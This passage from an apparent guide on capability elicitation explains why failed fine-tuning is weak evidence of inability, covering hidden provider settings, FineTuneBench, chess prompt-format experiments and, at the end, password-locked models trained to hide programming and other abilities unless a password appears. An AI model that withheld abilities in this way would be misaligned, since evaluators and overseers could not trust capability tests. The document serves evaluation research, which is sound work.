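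If several formats all fail, an unlucky choice of format becomes a less likely explanation, but only if the formats differ in ways that could matter. Adding "please" to every question, for example, would create a second dataset with almost exactly the same risks of failure.

#### Plotting accuracy against the amount of data

She can train separate models on 75, 150, 300 and 600 dates and plot each model's accuracy on new dates. If accuracy rises with more training data, that suggests she stopped too early, so her failure is weak evidence that 2,400 examples would also fail. If accuracy stays at chance, she has less reason to think that a little more data would help.

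A flat curve still does not rule out a sudden jump with more data. One of the small networks described earlier went from poor to perfect accuracy on familiar kinds of question when its training data doubled, and someone who stopped before the doubling could have missed the improvement. The curve is evidence about the amounts of data tested and, more weakly, about slightly larger amounts.

#### Repeating the experiment on an open model

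Even if all these checks succeed, the provider's training method may still be the obstacle. To test this, the researcher needs a model whose weights she can download. She can train two copies on the same data, one with a small adapter and one by full fine-tuning. If only full fine-tuning succeeds, the use of an adapter is a plausible explanation for the original failure too. If both succeed, she knows that the data can teach the task to at least one model, even with an adapter.

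If both attempts fail, the data may be inadequate or the task may be hard for models of that kind, so the provider's method is no longer the only possible explanation. In all of these cases, the researcher has not tested the provider's model with full fine-tuning. An open model has different weights and earlier training, and it may be weaker, so she learns more from the replication about the data and the method than about the provider's model.

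Even with controls, estimating s, the chance that all the runs share a fatal flaw, is partly a matter of judgement. If the controls persuade an evaluator that s is 5% rather than 50%, and each run would otherwise have a 60% chance of success, then the chance that a capable model fails all five runs is about 6%. METR asks evaluators to make a similar judgement in words, by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that another team probably couldn't improve on it much. Ideally another team then tries. METR concedes that if that team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring a large gain within a week.

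### Writing a conclusion that the controls support

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim describes only the test configuration unless it specifies how the researchers elicited the model's performance. A claim that a model can't do something needs the same detail and should also describe the controls.

METR was suitably cautious in interpreting its own failed attempt to improve GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks that required using tools. It tried better prompts, better tools and a second model trained to choose among possible actions. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as some evidence that large gains are not easy once a developer has competently trained a model for such work. It did not conclude that GPT-4 had reached its limit, noting that OpenAI's API offered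 only supervised fine-tuning, probably of a restricted kind, and that full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results.

An overstated conclusion to the weekday experiment, invented here like the experiment itself, might read:

"We fine-tuned the model on 600 dates and it still performed at chance. It is incapable of calendar arithmetic."

Suppose the researcher had in fact run a sweep, changed the format and included a positive control. She could then write:

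"We used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to name the weekday of a date without a chain of thought. We trained on up to 600 dates from 1900 to 1999, with five learning rates, two date formats and three seeds. With 600 examples, all thirty checkpoints reproduced at least 99% of their training answers, but the checkpoint that did best on our tuning set scored at chance on a separate set of dates. Accuracy was no higher with 600 examples than with 75. Using the same search, we taught the model to give the day of the year with 96% accuracy. We conclude that supervised fine-tuning through this interface is unlikely to teach this model to name weekdays directly from 600 examples or fewer. We did not test larger datasets, reinforcement fine-tuning or full fine-tuning."

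The day-of-year control is the main justification for the word "unlikely." If the model had failed that task too, the researcher would have had good reason to suspect her procedure and little basis for any conclusion about weekdays. The model's success on it also refutes the original claim, because working out the day of the year is calendar arithmetic.

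## What the interface hides from the experimenter

Stated carefully, the weekday conclusion covers only training "through this interface", because the provider decides most of how the model is trained. The researcher chose her examples and three settings, while the provider chose which weights to change, how to change them and the underlying learning rate. If one of those choices suited her task badly, the job could fail even if the model would have learned weekdays under different training.

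### Settings that customers cannot see

In its guide to supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI says it uses customers' data to update the model's weights. It doesn't name the method or the optimiser (the algorithm that turns the loss into weight adjustments). It promises a "full model checkpoint" after each epoch, but that could mean that training changes the whole model, or only that the customer gets a complete version to use.

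Researchers have had to guess how OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains models. *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations* (2023) infers from OpenAI's business model that the company trains low-rank adapters, which are much cheaper to store than whole models. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) makes the same assumption and reports that OpenAI's documentation did not explain the learning-rate multiplier. *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025) describes training GPT-3.5 through the service without being able to know for sure what procedure the service used. The assumption that OpenAI trains adapters is reasonable, but the company does not seem to have confirmed it. Google reveals a little more, because it lets customers choose an adapter size,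 so they know that it trains an adapter.

A researcher who sets the multiplier to 2 doubles a learning rate she doesn't know, and the right rate depends on the fine-tuning method, which is also hidden. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) reports that adapters learn best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in very short runs. If a provider's default is wrong by that much for some task, a sweep from half to twice the default will miss every rate that works. At one point, OpenAI's customers could not run even that sweep. In *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer who wanted to set the multiplier and batch size learned that only the number of epochs was still adjustable.

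The provider also decides where an adapter goes. Each layer of a transformer has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and usually larger matrices, called the MLP, which process each token separately. Thinking Machines Lab compared two adapters of almost equal size on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. The adapter on the attention matrices (0.25 billion weights) did significantly worse than the one on the MLP (0.24 billion), and the company saw the same pattern on a small dataset. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment on LLaMA 7B, in which adapters on two of the attention matrices fell short of full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. A model could therefore fail to learn a task through a service that adapted only the attention matrices, even if the same amount of training elsewhere in the network would teach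 it that task.

A larger adapter does not always help either. Its effect on the model depends on a scaling factor, usually α/r, where r is the adapter's rank (the width of its two thin matrices, 8 in the earlier example) and α is a constant. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that this factor shrinks the effective update as the rank grows, which can stall the training of large adapters. A customer who asks Google for a bigger adapter doesn't know whether Google raises α to compensate. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 for every rank and could not improve on it, but an experiment described below found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with α at 512.

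One step hidden from the experimenter is truncation. OpenAI removes the end of any training example that exceeds the model's limit, which is 65,536 tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If an example consists of a very long document followed by a question and an answer, truncation could remove the answer. The model would then train on the document without the answer, and a researcher who had not counted the tokens might conclude that the model can't understand long documents.

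### How much an adapter can cost

Even a well-placed adapter with a good learning rate might be too weak for some tasks. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, using Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. They trained it on programming and mathematics with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. For each subject, they trained on questions with answers (73 million tokens for programming, 103 million for mathematics) and, separately, on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages.

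After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The rank-256 adapter matched it with 49.8%, but rank 64 reached only 41.7% and rank 16 only 35.8% after four epochs. The gap was small in mathematics, where full fine-tuning scored 64.2% on a test of school word problems, compared with 63.4% for rank 256 and 62.4% for rank 64. When the training data was billions of tokens of ordinary text, no adapter matched full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on mathematical web pages reached 29.3% on the same word problems, while the best adapter reached 20.3%.

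Few customers upload close to 73 million tokens, and the evidence suggests that adapters compare better with full fine-tuning on small datasets. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512, again searching for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, adapters reached the same loss as full fine-tuning after the same number of examples. Low-rank adapters fell behind only after a certain amount of training, and sooner at lower ranks, as if they had run out of capacity.

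The company explains this by roughly estimating how much information an adapter can store. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about two bits per weight. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has three million weights on Llama-3.1-8B, so it could store about six million bits. The researcher's 600 weekday labels contain about 1,700 bits, so on this estimate the adapter could store them more than 3,000 times over.

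The same count explains part of the gap Biderman and colleagues found between adapters and full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama-2-7B has about 40 million weights and can store roughly 80 million bits, so 73 million tokens of programming questions may have nearly filled it. But the rank-64 adapter had four times as much room and still finished eight points behind full fine-tuning. Something other than storage must account for that difference, unless it is partly noise. Eight points is only about 13 test problems.

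The studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines Lab compared losses, while Biderman and colleagues checked whether the model's programs worked. Two models can have almost the same average loss but differ in how often they get a whole answer right, because one wrong token can make a program or a sum fail. We also can't tell from the count of bits whether a low-rank change can carry out a particular calculation. An adapter with room for 600 weekdays might be able to store a list of them but still be poorly suited to implementing the calendar rule.

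Other comparisons mostly favour adapters. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, adapters averaged only 1.96 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a small older model. The kind of adapter seems to matter little. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with several variants, and no two methods differed by more than 1.67% in mathematics or 2.15% in programming at any rank.

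With reinforcement fine-tuning, a small adapter is even less likely to be the cause of a failure. Thinking Machines Lab rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics problems and found that adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Each scored answer gives the model about one bit of information, so 32 answers to each of 10,000 problems provide at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has about ten times that many weights.

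Switching to full fine-tuning could even make results worse, because it tends to damage other abilities more than training an adapter does. After the programming questions, Biderman and colleagues gave their models three tests of common sense and general knowledge. The fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% and the rank-64 adapter 50.9%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters usually forget less even when both methods fit the training task equally well. If a task relies on knowledge from earlier training, an adapter may therefore work better.

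Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in these results. As timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) points out, it published them the same week it launched Tinker, a training service built on LoRA. But it ran the experiments on open models, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce them with free software. Tinker is also more open than OpenAI's service about how it trains models, so its customers know they are training an adapter and can look up what adapters do badly.

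If a fine-tuning job with a few hundred examples fails, the fact that the provider probably used a small adapter is a weak explanation by itself. It is a better explanation if the adapter covered only the attention matrices or if the learning rate was far off, but OpenAI's customers can't check either. A weak adapter is also one suspected cause of the chess failure described in the next section.

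### How well commercial services taught new facts

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran the same training on three OpenAI models and two Google models through two commercial services. They tried to teach the models four kinds of fact: 50 items of news from September 2024, 150 details about 25 invented people, 50 changes to medical guidelines, and 50 invented new names for parts of a programming library. They trained the models on questions with short answers, then tested them on the same questions and on altered versions that needed the same facts.

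The experimenters kept the default learning rate and a batch size of 1, trained for up to 30 epochs on new facts and 20 on changed ones, and reported each model's best score. The first figure in each table cell is accuracy on the training questions. The second is accuracy on reworded questions for news and people, short patient cases for medicine, and one-line programs for code.

| Model | News | Invented people | Medical changes | Code changes |
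|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 98% | 100% / 89% | 96% / 54% | 100% / 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% / 66% | 99% / 35% | 60% / 36% | 100% / 6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 56% | 91% / 19% | 72% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% / 0% | 4% / 2% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 26% / 22% | 0% / 0% |

The Gemini models barely learned their fine-tuning data. After 30 passes through 50 short answers about the news, Gemini 1.5 Pro could not reproduce any of them. A model of that kind very probably has room for 50 short answers, so the fine-tuning service is a much more likely cause of the failure than the model. When asked about the invented people, the Gemini models usually still replied that no such person was known. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the earlier training that had taught the models to reply this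 way.

They left Google's adapter size at its default. A bigger adapter might have helped, but by the count of bits above, even a tiny one should hold 50 answers. A learning rate that was too low seems a more likely cause of the failure. Their small trials of other rates and batch sizes brought no improvement, but they don't report which models those trials covered. They also don't report any task that Google's service taught well, which would have served as a positive control. Their result is good evidence that Google's service did badly with near-default settings in late 2024, but it shows almost nothing about what Gemini 1.5 could learn.

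Wu and colleagues' headline figure is that the five models correctly answered an average of 37% of altered questions about new facts. The three OpenAI models averaged about 60%, while the two Gemini models, which had hardly learned the facts, averaged about 1%. The overall average combines failures to learn new facts with failures to generalise from them, so it is not a good measure of how well language models generalise.

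The OpenAI results are harder to interpret. All three models learned every news answer, but on reworded questions GPT-4o mini scored 98% and GPT-4o, the larger model, only 56%. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models memorise new information more easily through fine-tuning. OpenAI's default settings may also have suited the smaller model better, or OpenAI may train the two models in different ways. Nobody outside the company can distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4o's low score surely doesn't reflect an inability to understand reworded questions, since it understands them easily when the relevant fact is in the prompt.

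The number of epochs mattered too. OpenAI's models had memorised their training answers within 10 to 20 epochs, but their scores on altered questions kept rising up to 30. Someone who followed OpenAI's advice to add one or two epochs, or who stopped once the training answers were right, would have recorded lower scores on the altered questions. Since OpenAI keeps only the last three checkpoints, a researcher who runs 30 epochs can't go back and test the model from the fifth.

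Some failures persisted at every setting that Wu and colleagues tried. When they moved a news question to a future year, so that the model should have declined to answer, no model scored above 10%. Training also brought little or no improvement on questions that compared two invented people, such as which was heavier. The models had stored each fact in a form they could not use for the comparison, much as in the two-step experiments described earlier. These results are better evidence of a general weakness in this kind of training, because they held for three models that had learned the facts. However, they still concern only one provider's method and one range of settings.

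### Rejected jobs and unannounced changes

Providers screen training data for harmful content, and a job that fails the screening produces no model to test. On its Azure cloud platform, Microsoft stops the job without charge, names the categories of harm it found and asks the customer to fix the data. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that Azure rejected because 70 lines were flagged as violent. Ayala's organisation needed those lines to train a classifier. OpenAI's customers have complained of rejections they could not explain, for instance in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*.

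A job can also fail after training has succeeded. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer posted the log of a job that had trained GPT-4.1 mini and created a finished model. OpenAI's safety check then failed three times with an internal error, so the job counted as failed. Researchers should exclude such jobs when they count failed attempts.

Changes to the service are harder to notice. Another customer reports in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset had passed OpenAI's safety tests and later failed them, with the same seed and settings. A reply in the thread mentioned an update by OpenAI to stop this from happening again, which suggests that the cause was on OpenAI's side. The customer noticed because the job failed. If OpenAI had changed the default learning rate instead, the job would have finished and produced a better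 or worse model, with nothing in the results to explain why.

Such a change could undermine a positive control. Suppose that in March the weekday researcher taught the model the day of the year, and in June she tried to teach it weekdays. If the provider changed its training method in between, her success in March is weak evidence that the method could have worked in June. She can guard against this by running the control and the main task in the same week and repeating the control at the end.

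### Which models customers could train

The provider also decides which models customers may train, so a failure on an available model may be weak evidence about the provider's best one. According to its guides, OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. A researcher therefore cannot use this interface to apply reinforcement fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 or supervised fine-tuning to a stronger reasoning model.

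OpenAI seems never to have opened GPT-5 or any later model to self-serve fine-tuning. youngju.dev's *OpenAI RFT with Custom Graders* (2026) reports that when OpenAI made reinforcement fine-tuning generally available on o4-mini in October 2025, it offered GPT-5 only in a private beta. Microsoft also lists GPT-5 as a private preview on Azure. A few invited customers may therefore have results for GPT-5, but all the failures that ordinary customers could produce and others could check come from older models.

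### What the closure does to the evidence

OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to its published timeline, OpenAI stopped accepting new jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027.

After 6 January, nobody can use OpenAI's fine-tuning service to try a new learning rate, add a missing control or train on better examples. Eight days later, on 14 January, OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them. After that, nobody can put new questions to the old checkpoints, for example to find out whether a wrong answer was a real attempt at the task. A few checkpoints might survive, because OpenAI may let some developers pay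 for dedicated capacity to keep a model running.

Of the failures discussed so far, the closure affects the OpenAI half of FineTuneBench and the two-step experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Teams new to OpenAI's service have been unable to repeat either since May 2026, and established customers can do so only until 6 January. After that, no one will be able to run another fine-tuning job to test whether GPT-4o's 19% score on reworded questions about invented people came from the model or from OpenAI's default settings.

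Losing the ability to rerun an experiment mainly weakens claims that a model can't do something. A well-documented success is still a lower bound on the model's capability even if nobody can repeat it, although readers have to trust the report. If fine-tuning failed and researchers didn't know how likely it was to detect the capability, they can't find out now, because they can no longer run the control that might have shown the training was strong enough. They can still train an open model on the same data, but that tests a different model.

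OpenAI's timeline covers only its own platform. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models separately, so some retests may remain possible on Azure for a while, but Microsoft may use different defaults or a different training method. A job that failed at OpenAI but succeeded on Azure would refute the claim that the model could not learn the task. If the job failed again, the two failures might still share a cause that neither company has disclosed.

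## When the format of the training data causes the failure

A customer can't see most of a provider's training settings but does decide how to write the training examples. That choice can affect how well fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has, even when the examples are clear. Chapman (2024), in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, tested this by fine-tuning an OpenAI model to play chess from the same games in two layouts. A human player could easily follow either layout, but the model made illegal moves much more often with one of them, and training did not close the gap.

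### One game in two layouts

Chapman used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model whose input is a conversation divided into messages from the user and from the model (the "assistant"). The moves were in standard algebraic notation, where e4 means a pawn moves to e4 and Nc3 means a knight moves to c3. Here is the opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nc3 in each layout. The model has to supply Black's next move in both.

| Layout | What the model receives after its instructions |
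|---|---|
| Single block | One user message: "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3" |
| Alternating messages | Three messages: "e4" from the user, "e5" from the assistant, "Nc3" from the user |

Each layout had several versions. The single-block versions had different instructions, such as to give moves at a level of 2000 Elo, a chess rating typical of a strong club player. One alternating version numbered White's moves, and another replaced the notation with phrases such as "pawn to e4".

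Chapman tested every version on about 6,000 human games, 500 games between different strengths of the chess program Stockfish, and 300 games played by OpenAI models. The model had to choose the next move at a random point in each game. Chapman mainly measured how often it chose an illegal move. A second measure, regret, was how much worse the position was after the model's move than it would have been after Stockfish's choice.

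Before fine-tuning, the best prompts led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little more than 25%. The alternating layout did worse than the single block, but so did some changes of wording, so the layout did not yet seem to be a different kind of problem. Repeating the request for a move at the end of the message helped a lot. Adding three sample moves to the instructions made the results much worse, perhaps partly because one of them, "Raxd3#", was miswritten as "aRxd3#".

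Fine-tuning removed most of the differences due to wording, but not the difference between layouts. The trained models' illegal-move rates fell into two clusters, with every single-block version in the lower one and every alternating version in the higher one. Regret also favored the single-block layout, but less clearly. Chapman could compare regret only on positions where every model had made a legal move, which excluded many of the positions that were hard for the models.

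Chapman also measured how often two models chose the same move. The five models trained on single blocks agreed with one another more often than any others did, which suggests that they had converged on much the same way of playing. The models trained on alternating messages had not converged on it, since they agreed with the single-block models less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did when given single blocks without fine-tuning.

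None of the trained models matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Chapman gave it the record of an imaginary world championship game, with the players' names and ratings and a win for its side as the result. Without fine-tuning, it made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. Differences in error rate add up over a game. If errors are independent, a player with a 0.25% error rate gets through 40 moves without an illegal one in about 90% of games. At a 5% error rate, that happens in 13% of games, and at 25%, in about one game in 100,000.

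People had underestimated OpenAI's models at chess before. The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that ChatGPT, known for making illegal moves, could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt. According to a later edit, even this was too low, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct consistently plays legal moves at 1800 to 2000 Elo. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described that model's ability in the week of its release and noted that, until then, only machine learning models designed for games had been good at chess. However, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has different weights from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its results are not a lower bound on what the chat model can do. Chapman suspected that either the chat format or the training that produces a chat model was limiting GPT-3.5 Turbo's play, but the experiment can't separate the two.

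### What an evaluator would have missed

An evaluator could easily have tried only the alternating layout, since taking turns is a natural way to play chess with a chat model. If she had trained a model on each of several versions of that layout, similar error rates would have looked like the model's limit. But they would have been little more evidence of a limit than a single result, because every version had the same flaw.

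The single-block result shows that she would have been wrong. It is a lower bound on the performance a customer could get from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it is better than any result from the alternating layout.

In this experiment, teaching the model to use its existing chess ability in a new format was not a small job, or at least it took more fine-tuning than the model was given. Chapman was criticising a common line of reasoning in which evaluators pick a sensible prompt format, fine-tune on good examples, and conclude that nobody else could get much better results for much less money. They assume that the format makes little difference once the model has been trained on it. On this view, the model learned nearly all of its chess in pre-training, so fine-tuning only has to connect the question to that ability, which should be easy in any clear format.

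The danger grows with the number of people trying different formats. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of reasonable formats would give much better results than the evaluator's. If she tries five formats at random, she has a 14% chance of finding at least one of them. If 100 other people each try one at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one person will.

### Objections to the general claim

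Chapman's original title was a claim about fine-tuning in general, and Chapman wrote in the abstract that fine-tuned performance gives "very little information" about what many people trying different formats could achieve. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, replied that the title was too strong, since the training might have been too short and the effect might be specific to GPT-3.5 and chess. The post now has the narrower title Roger suggested, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), but the general claim is still in the abstract.

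Roger also asked how many examples Chapman had used, and whether Chapman had searched over learning rates and epochs or run each format more than once. None of this information is in the post. In the password-locked experiments, a bad learning rate or too few epochs was enough to make fine-tuning far too weak. Roger suspected that OpenAI was training a very small adapter, which customers can't check. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of chess games in standard notation, so an unfamiliar layout might need many more examples, though Roger would have been surprised if it needed a vast number. If that is right, a larger fine-tuning job might have closed the gap.

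The training moves may also have differed between the two layouts. Chapman used "best of N" fine-tuning, which normally means taking several answers from the model and training it on the best one. If GPT-3.5 proposed worse moves in the alternating layout, the best of them would also have been worse. Roger asked whether training on ideal moves would have given the same result. Chapman later wrote that the models had learned to produce "only the optimal next move", which suggests that the training moves were the same in both layouts, but the original post doesn't explain how the moves were chosen.

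The alternating layout might also have changed what the model was trained to imitate, because it puts all the earlier moves by the model's side into assistant messages. If OpenAI's service trained on every assistant message, not just the last, the model would have learned to copy those earlier moves too, including the bad ones.

The post concludes that a bad layout does damage that is "robust to fine-tuning." This is an inability claim based on a set of failed runs with unknown settings, so the post makes a version of the mistake it warns against. The experiment does support the weaker claim that one training setup can give a much lower score than another equally reasonable one, and Chapman needed only that claim.

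A second commenter said that small changes in a training setup, including changes of format, often have large effects. Working very hard on fine-tuning might still bring out abilities more efficiently than working very hard on prompting, and the commenter thought this was closer to what people mean when they treat fine-tuned performance as an upper bound. The chess results are compatible with this claim about fine-tuning, because someone working very hard on it would try more than one layout.

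### Four ways to label a tweet

Chapman returned to the question with GPT-4o mini and a much easier task, deciding whether a tweet was positive or negative. The model can already do this when asked. To make training necessary, Chapman prompted it only to "evaluate" the text and output its evaluation, without specifying the kind of evaluation or the labels.

The four training sets contained the same 256 tweets and differed only in their labels, each of which was a single token. Chapman trained three models on each set through OpenAI's interface, with all 256 examples in one batch, so the service adjusted the weights once per epoch. With all four sets, the models learned to classify new English tweets well. Chapman then tried two changes that the training data had not included: translating the prompt and the tweets into French, and asking for the opposite of the model's evaluation.

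| Label for positive | Label for negative | Worked in French | Ever worked with inverted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Horizontal | Vertical | Yes | No |

When the label for positive was "0" or "Horizontal", no checkpoint from any of the three runs learned to handle the inverted instruction. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because models trained on all four sets did well on new tweets like those in training. A researcher who happened to choose "Horizontal" and "Vertical" might have concluded that fine-tuning could not teach GPT-4o mini to change how it classifies tweets when the instructions change.

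Chapman did not explain the pattern. A plausible explanation is that "Positive" and "1" let the model connect the task to a judgement it already understood and could then reverse, whereas "Horizontal" gave it only an arbitrary word to associate with cheerful tweets. The inverted instruction is also less clear when the numbers are already reversed.

The result is evidence mainly about small training sets. Chapman accepted that format should hardly matter if the examples are good enough to teach the task to an untrained network. With only 256 tweets, the model has to rely on what it learned in earlier training, and the labels affect which part of that learning it uses. Chapman called the demonstration "importantly limited" and had failed to extend it to a harder task, predicting how a row of cells changes under a simple rule. Chapman had also aimed to overturn published safety evaluations by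 finding better formats, but had not overturned any.

### Changing the prompt alone

In November 2024 the blogger dynomight tested a range of models at chess without training them. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), dynomight asked every model in the same way to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move in standard notation. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well, and it could compete with Stockfish on lower settings.

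A week later dynomight had GPT-4o playing almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the two changes that helped most were including three examples of a game with a valid next move and having the model repeat the whole game so far before adding its move. Dynomight called this repetition regurgitation. Three examples can't teach a model chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability that the first test did not show. Dynomight also did some fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

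Examples helped dynomight, who paired each input with the expected answer, but harmed the results of Chapman, who gave three moves, one of them miswritten, without any positions.

Regurgitation may work because it turns the conversation back into something like the text the model learned from. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games as lists of moves, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. When the model writes out the game again, its next move continues such a list. Unlike alternating messages, single blocks also look like these lists, which would explain Chapman's results if GPT-3.5 had similar training data. Repeating the game might also have helped as a chain of thought does, by giving the model more steps in which to keep track of the board.

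### Which differences in format matter

Later experiments on open models suggest that some changes of format matter a lot and others very little. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, when trained on chess, did markedly better writing their moves in standard algebraic notation than in UCI, which gives the starting and finishing squares (Nc3 becomes b1c3). The paper suggests that the models had seen much more of the standard notation in pre-training. But it made little difference whether the question gave the list of moves so far, a one-line description of the board called FEN, or both. These are all common ways to record chess, so this finding does not contradict Chapman's result for a less common layout.

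FEN can also support fairly strong play. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on FEN positions paired with their best moves, and it reached 1788 Elo against Stockfish when it could sample ten times. Training on what they call long-round data instead of short-round data added 350 Elo points. An evaluator who found a good format but chose the wrong games would still have seriously underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve.

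Comparing formats before training is not a reliable way to choose between them. Chapman's two layouts did not look fundamentally different until after fine-tuning. In a more recent chess project, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), three ways of writing out the board gave similar scores on an untrained Qwen2.5 model. The researchers chose a grid of characters, partly because it seemed to avoid uneven tokens. Late in training, they found that an empty square followed by a line break formed one token, but a pawn followed by a line break formed two. Adding a space before each line break would have fixed this, but they didn't retrain the model, so nobody knows how much the flaw hurt performance.

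A format that causes trouble for one model may be harmless for another. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested prompts without fine-tuning, found that Grok 3 Mini played about equally well with three board formats. OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with plain characters than with chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN.

The wording of the instructions seems to matter much less after training. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with ten other wordings of the instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the model ranked passages, the smallest model scored between 0.20 and 0.48 before training, depending on the wording, and between 0.48 and 0.55 after training with a short instruction. Using a longer, more detailed instruction for training instead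 lowered its average only from 0.52 to 0.50, and the largest model's from 0.74 to 0.73. This fits Chapman's finding that fine-tuning removed most of the differences between instructions but not between layouts.

Newer models may be less fragile in general. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models and models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive to the prompt, and that including a single example in the prompt reduces this sensitivity substantially. GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards, so the gap between its results with the two layouts could well be wider than a recent model's. But none of these studies repeats Chapman's comparison of layouts on a recent model, so we don't know how much of the problem remains.

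If format can decide the result, evaluators need to search over formats as they do over learning rates. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) proposes one method, which generates candidate prompts for each stage of training, measures how well each suits the current model, and trains with the most promising. A customer with only a fine-tuning interface could do a cruder search by running a small job in each of several layouts and spending the rest of the budget on the best one. The layouts would have to differ in structure, because every version of Chapman's alternating layout did worse than a single block.

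## How well fine-tuning recovers abilities known to be present

Fine-tuning missed an ability in the chess experiment, but we can't estimate how often that happens from one case. To measure the detection probability directly, researchers need models that are known to have an ability but don't display it. Such models rarely arise on their own, so researchers train a capable model to hide an ability, then check whether further training brings it back.

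### Locking a model with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models from open models with about seven billion weights. To hide programming ability, they started with DeepSeek Coder 7B and prepared a strong and a weak source of answers. The strong source was a copy of DeepSeek Coder trained on GPT-4's solutions, and the weak source was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They trained Pythia-1B to imitate the strong source because otherwise its answers often weren't real attempts at the problems.

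They then trained the original DeepSeek Coder on both sets of answers. The model learned to give the strong answer when the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared at both the beginning and end of a problem, and the weak answer otherwise. Most of the problems with weak answers included a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", presumably to keep the model from treating any extra sentence as the password.

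The finished model programs well with the password and about as badly as Pythia-1B without it. Anyone who knows the password can confirm that the ability is still there, and the model's score with the password is a ceiling. To unlock the model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct answers to fresh problems and tested it on another set, without using the password in either step.

They did this for four tasks. One was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In another, the critique task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a faulty program.

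| Task | Locked model | Source of good demonstrations | What fine-tuning restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | DeepSeek Coder 7B | GPT-4 | Nearly everything, often most of it from one demonstration |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek Math 7B | GPT-4 | Nearly everything, often most of it from one demonstration |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | The answer key | Nearly everything, but only with a few hundred demonstrations |
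| Critiques | DeepSeek Coder 7B | GPT-4 | A quick gain, then a plateau well below the ceiling |

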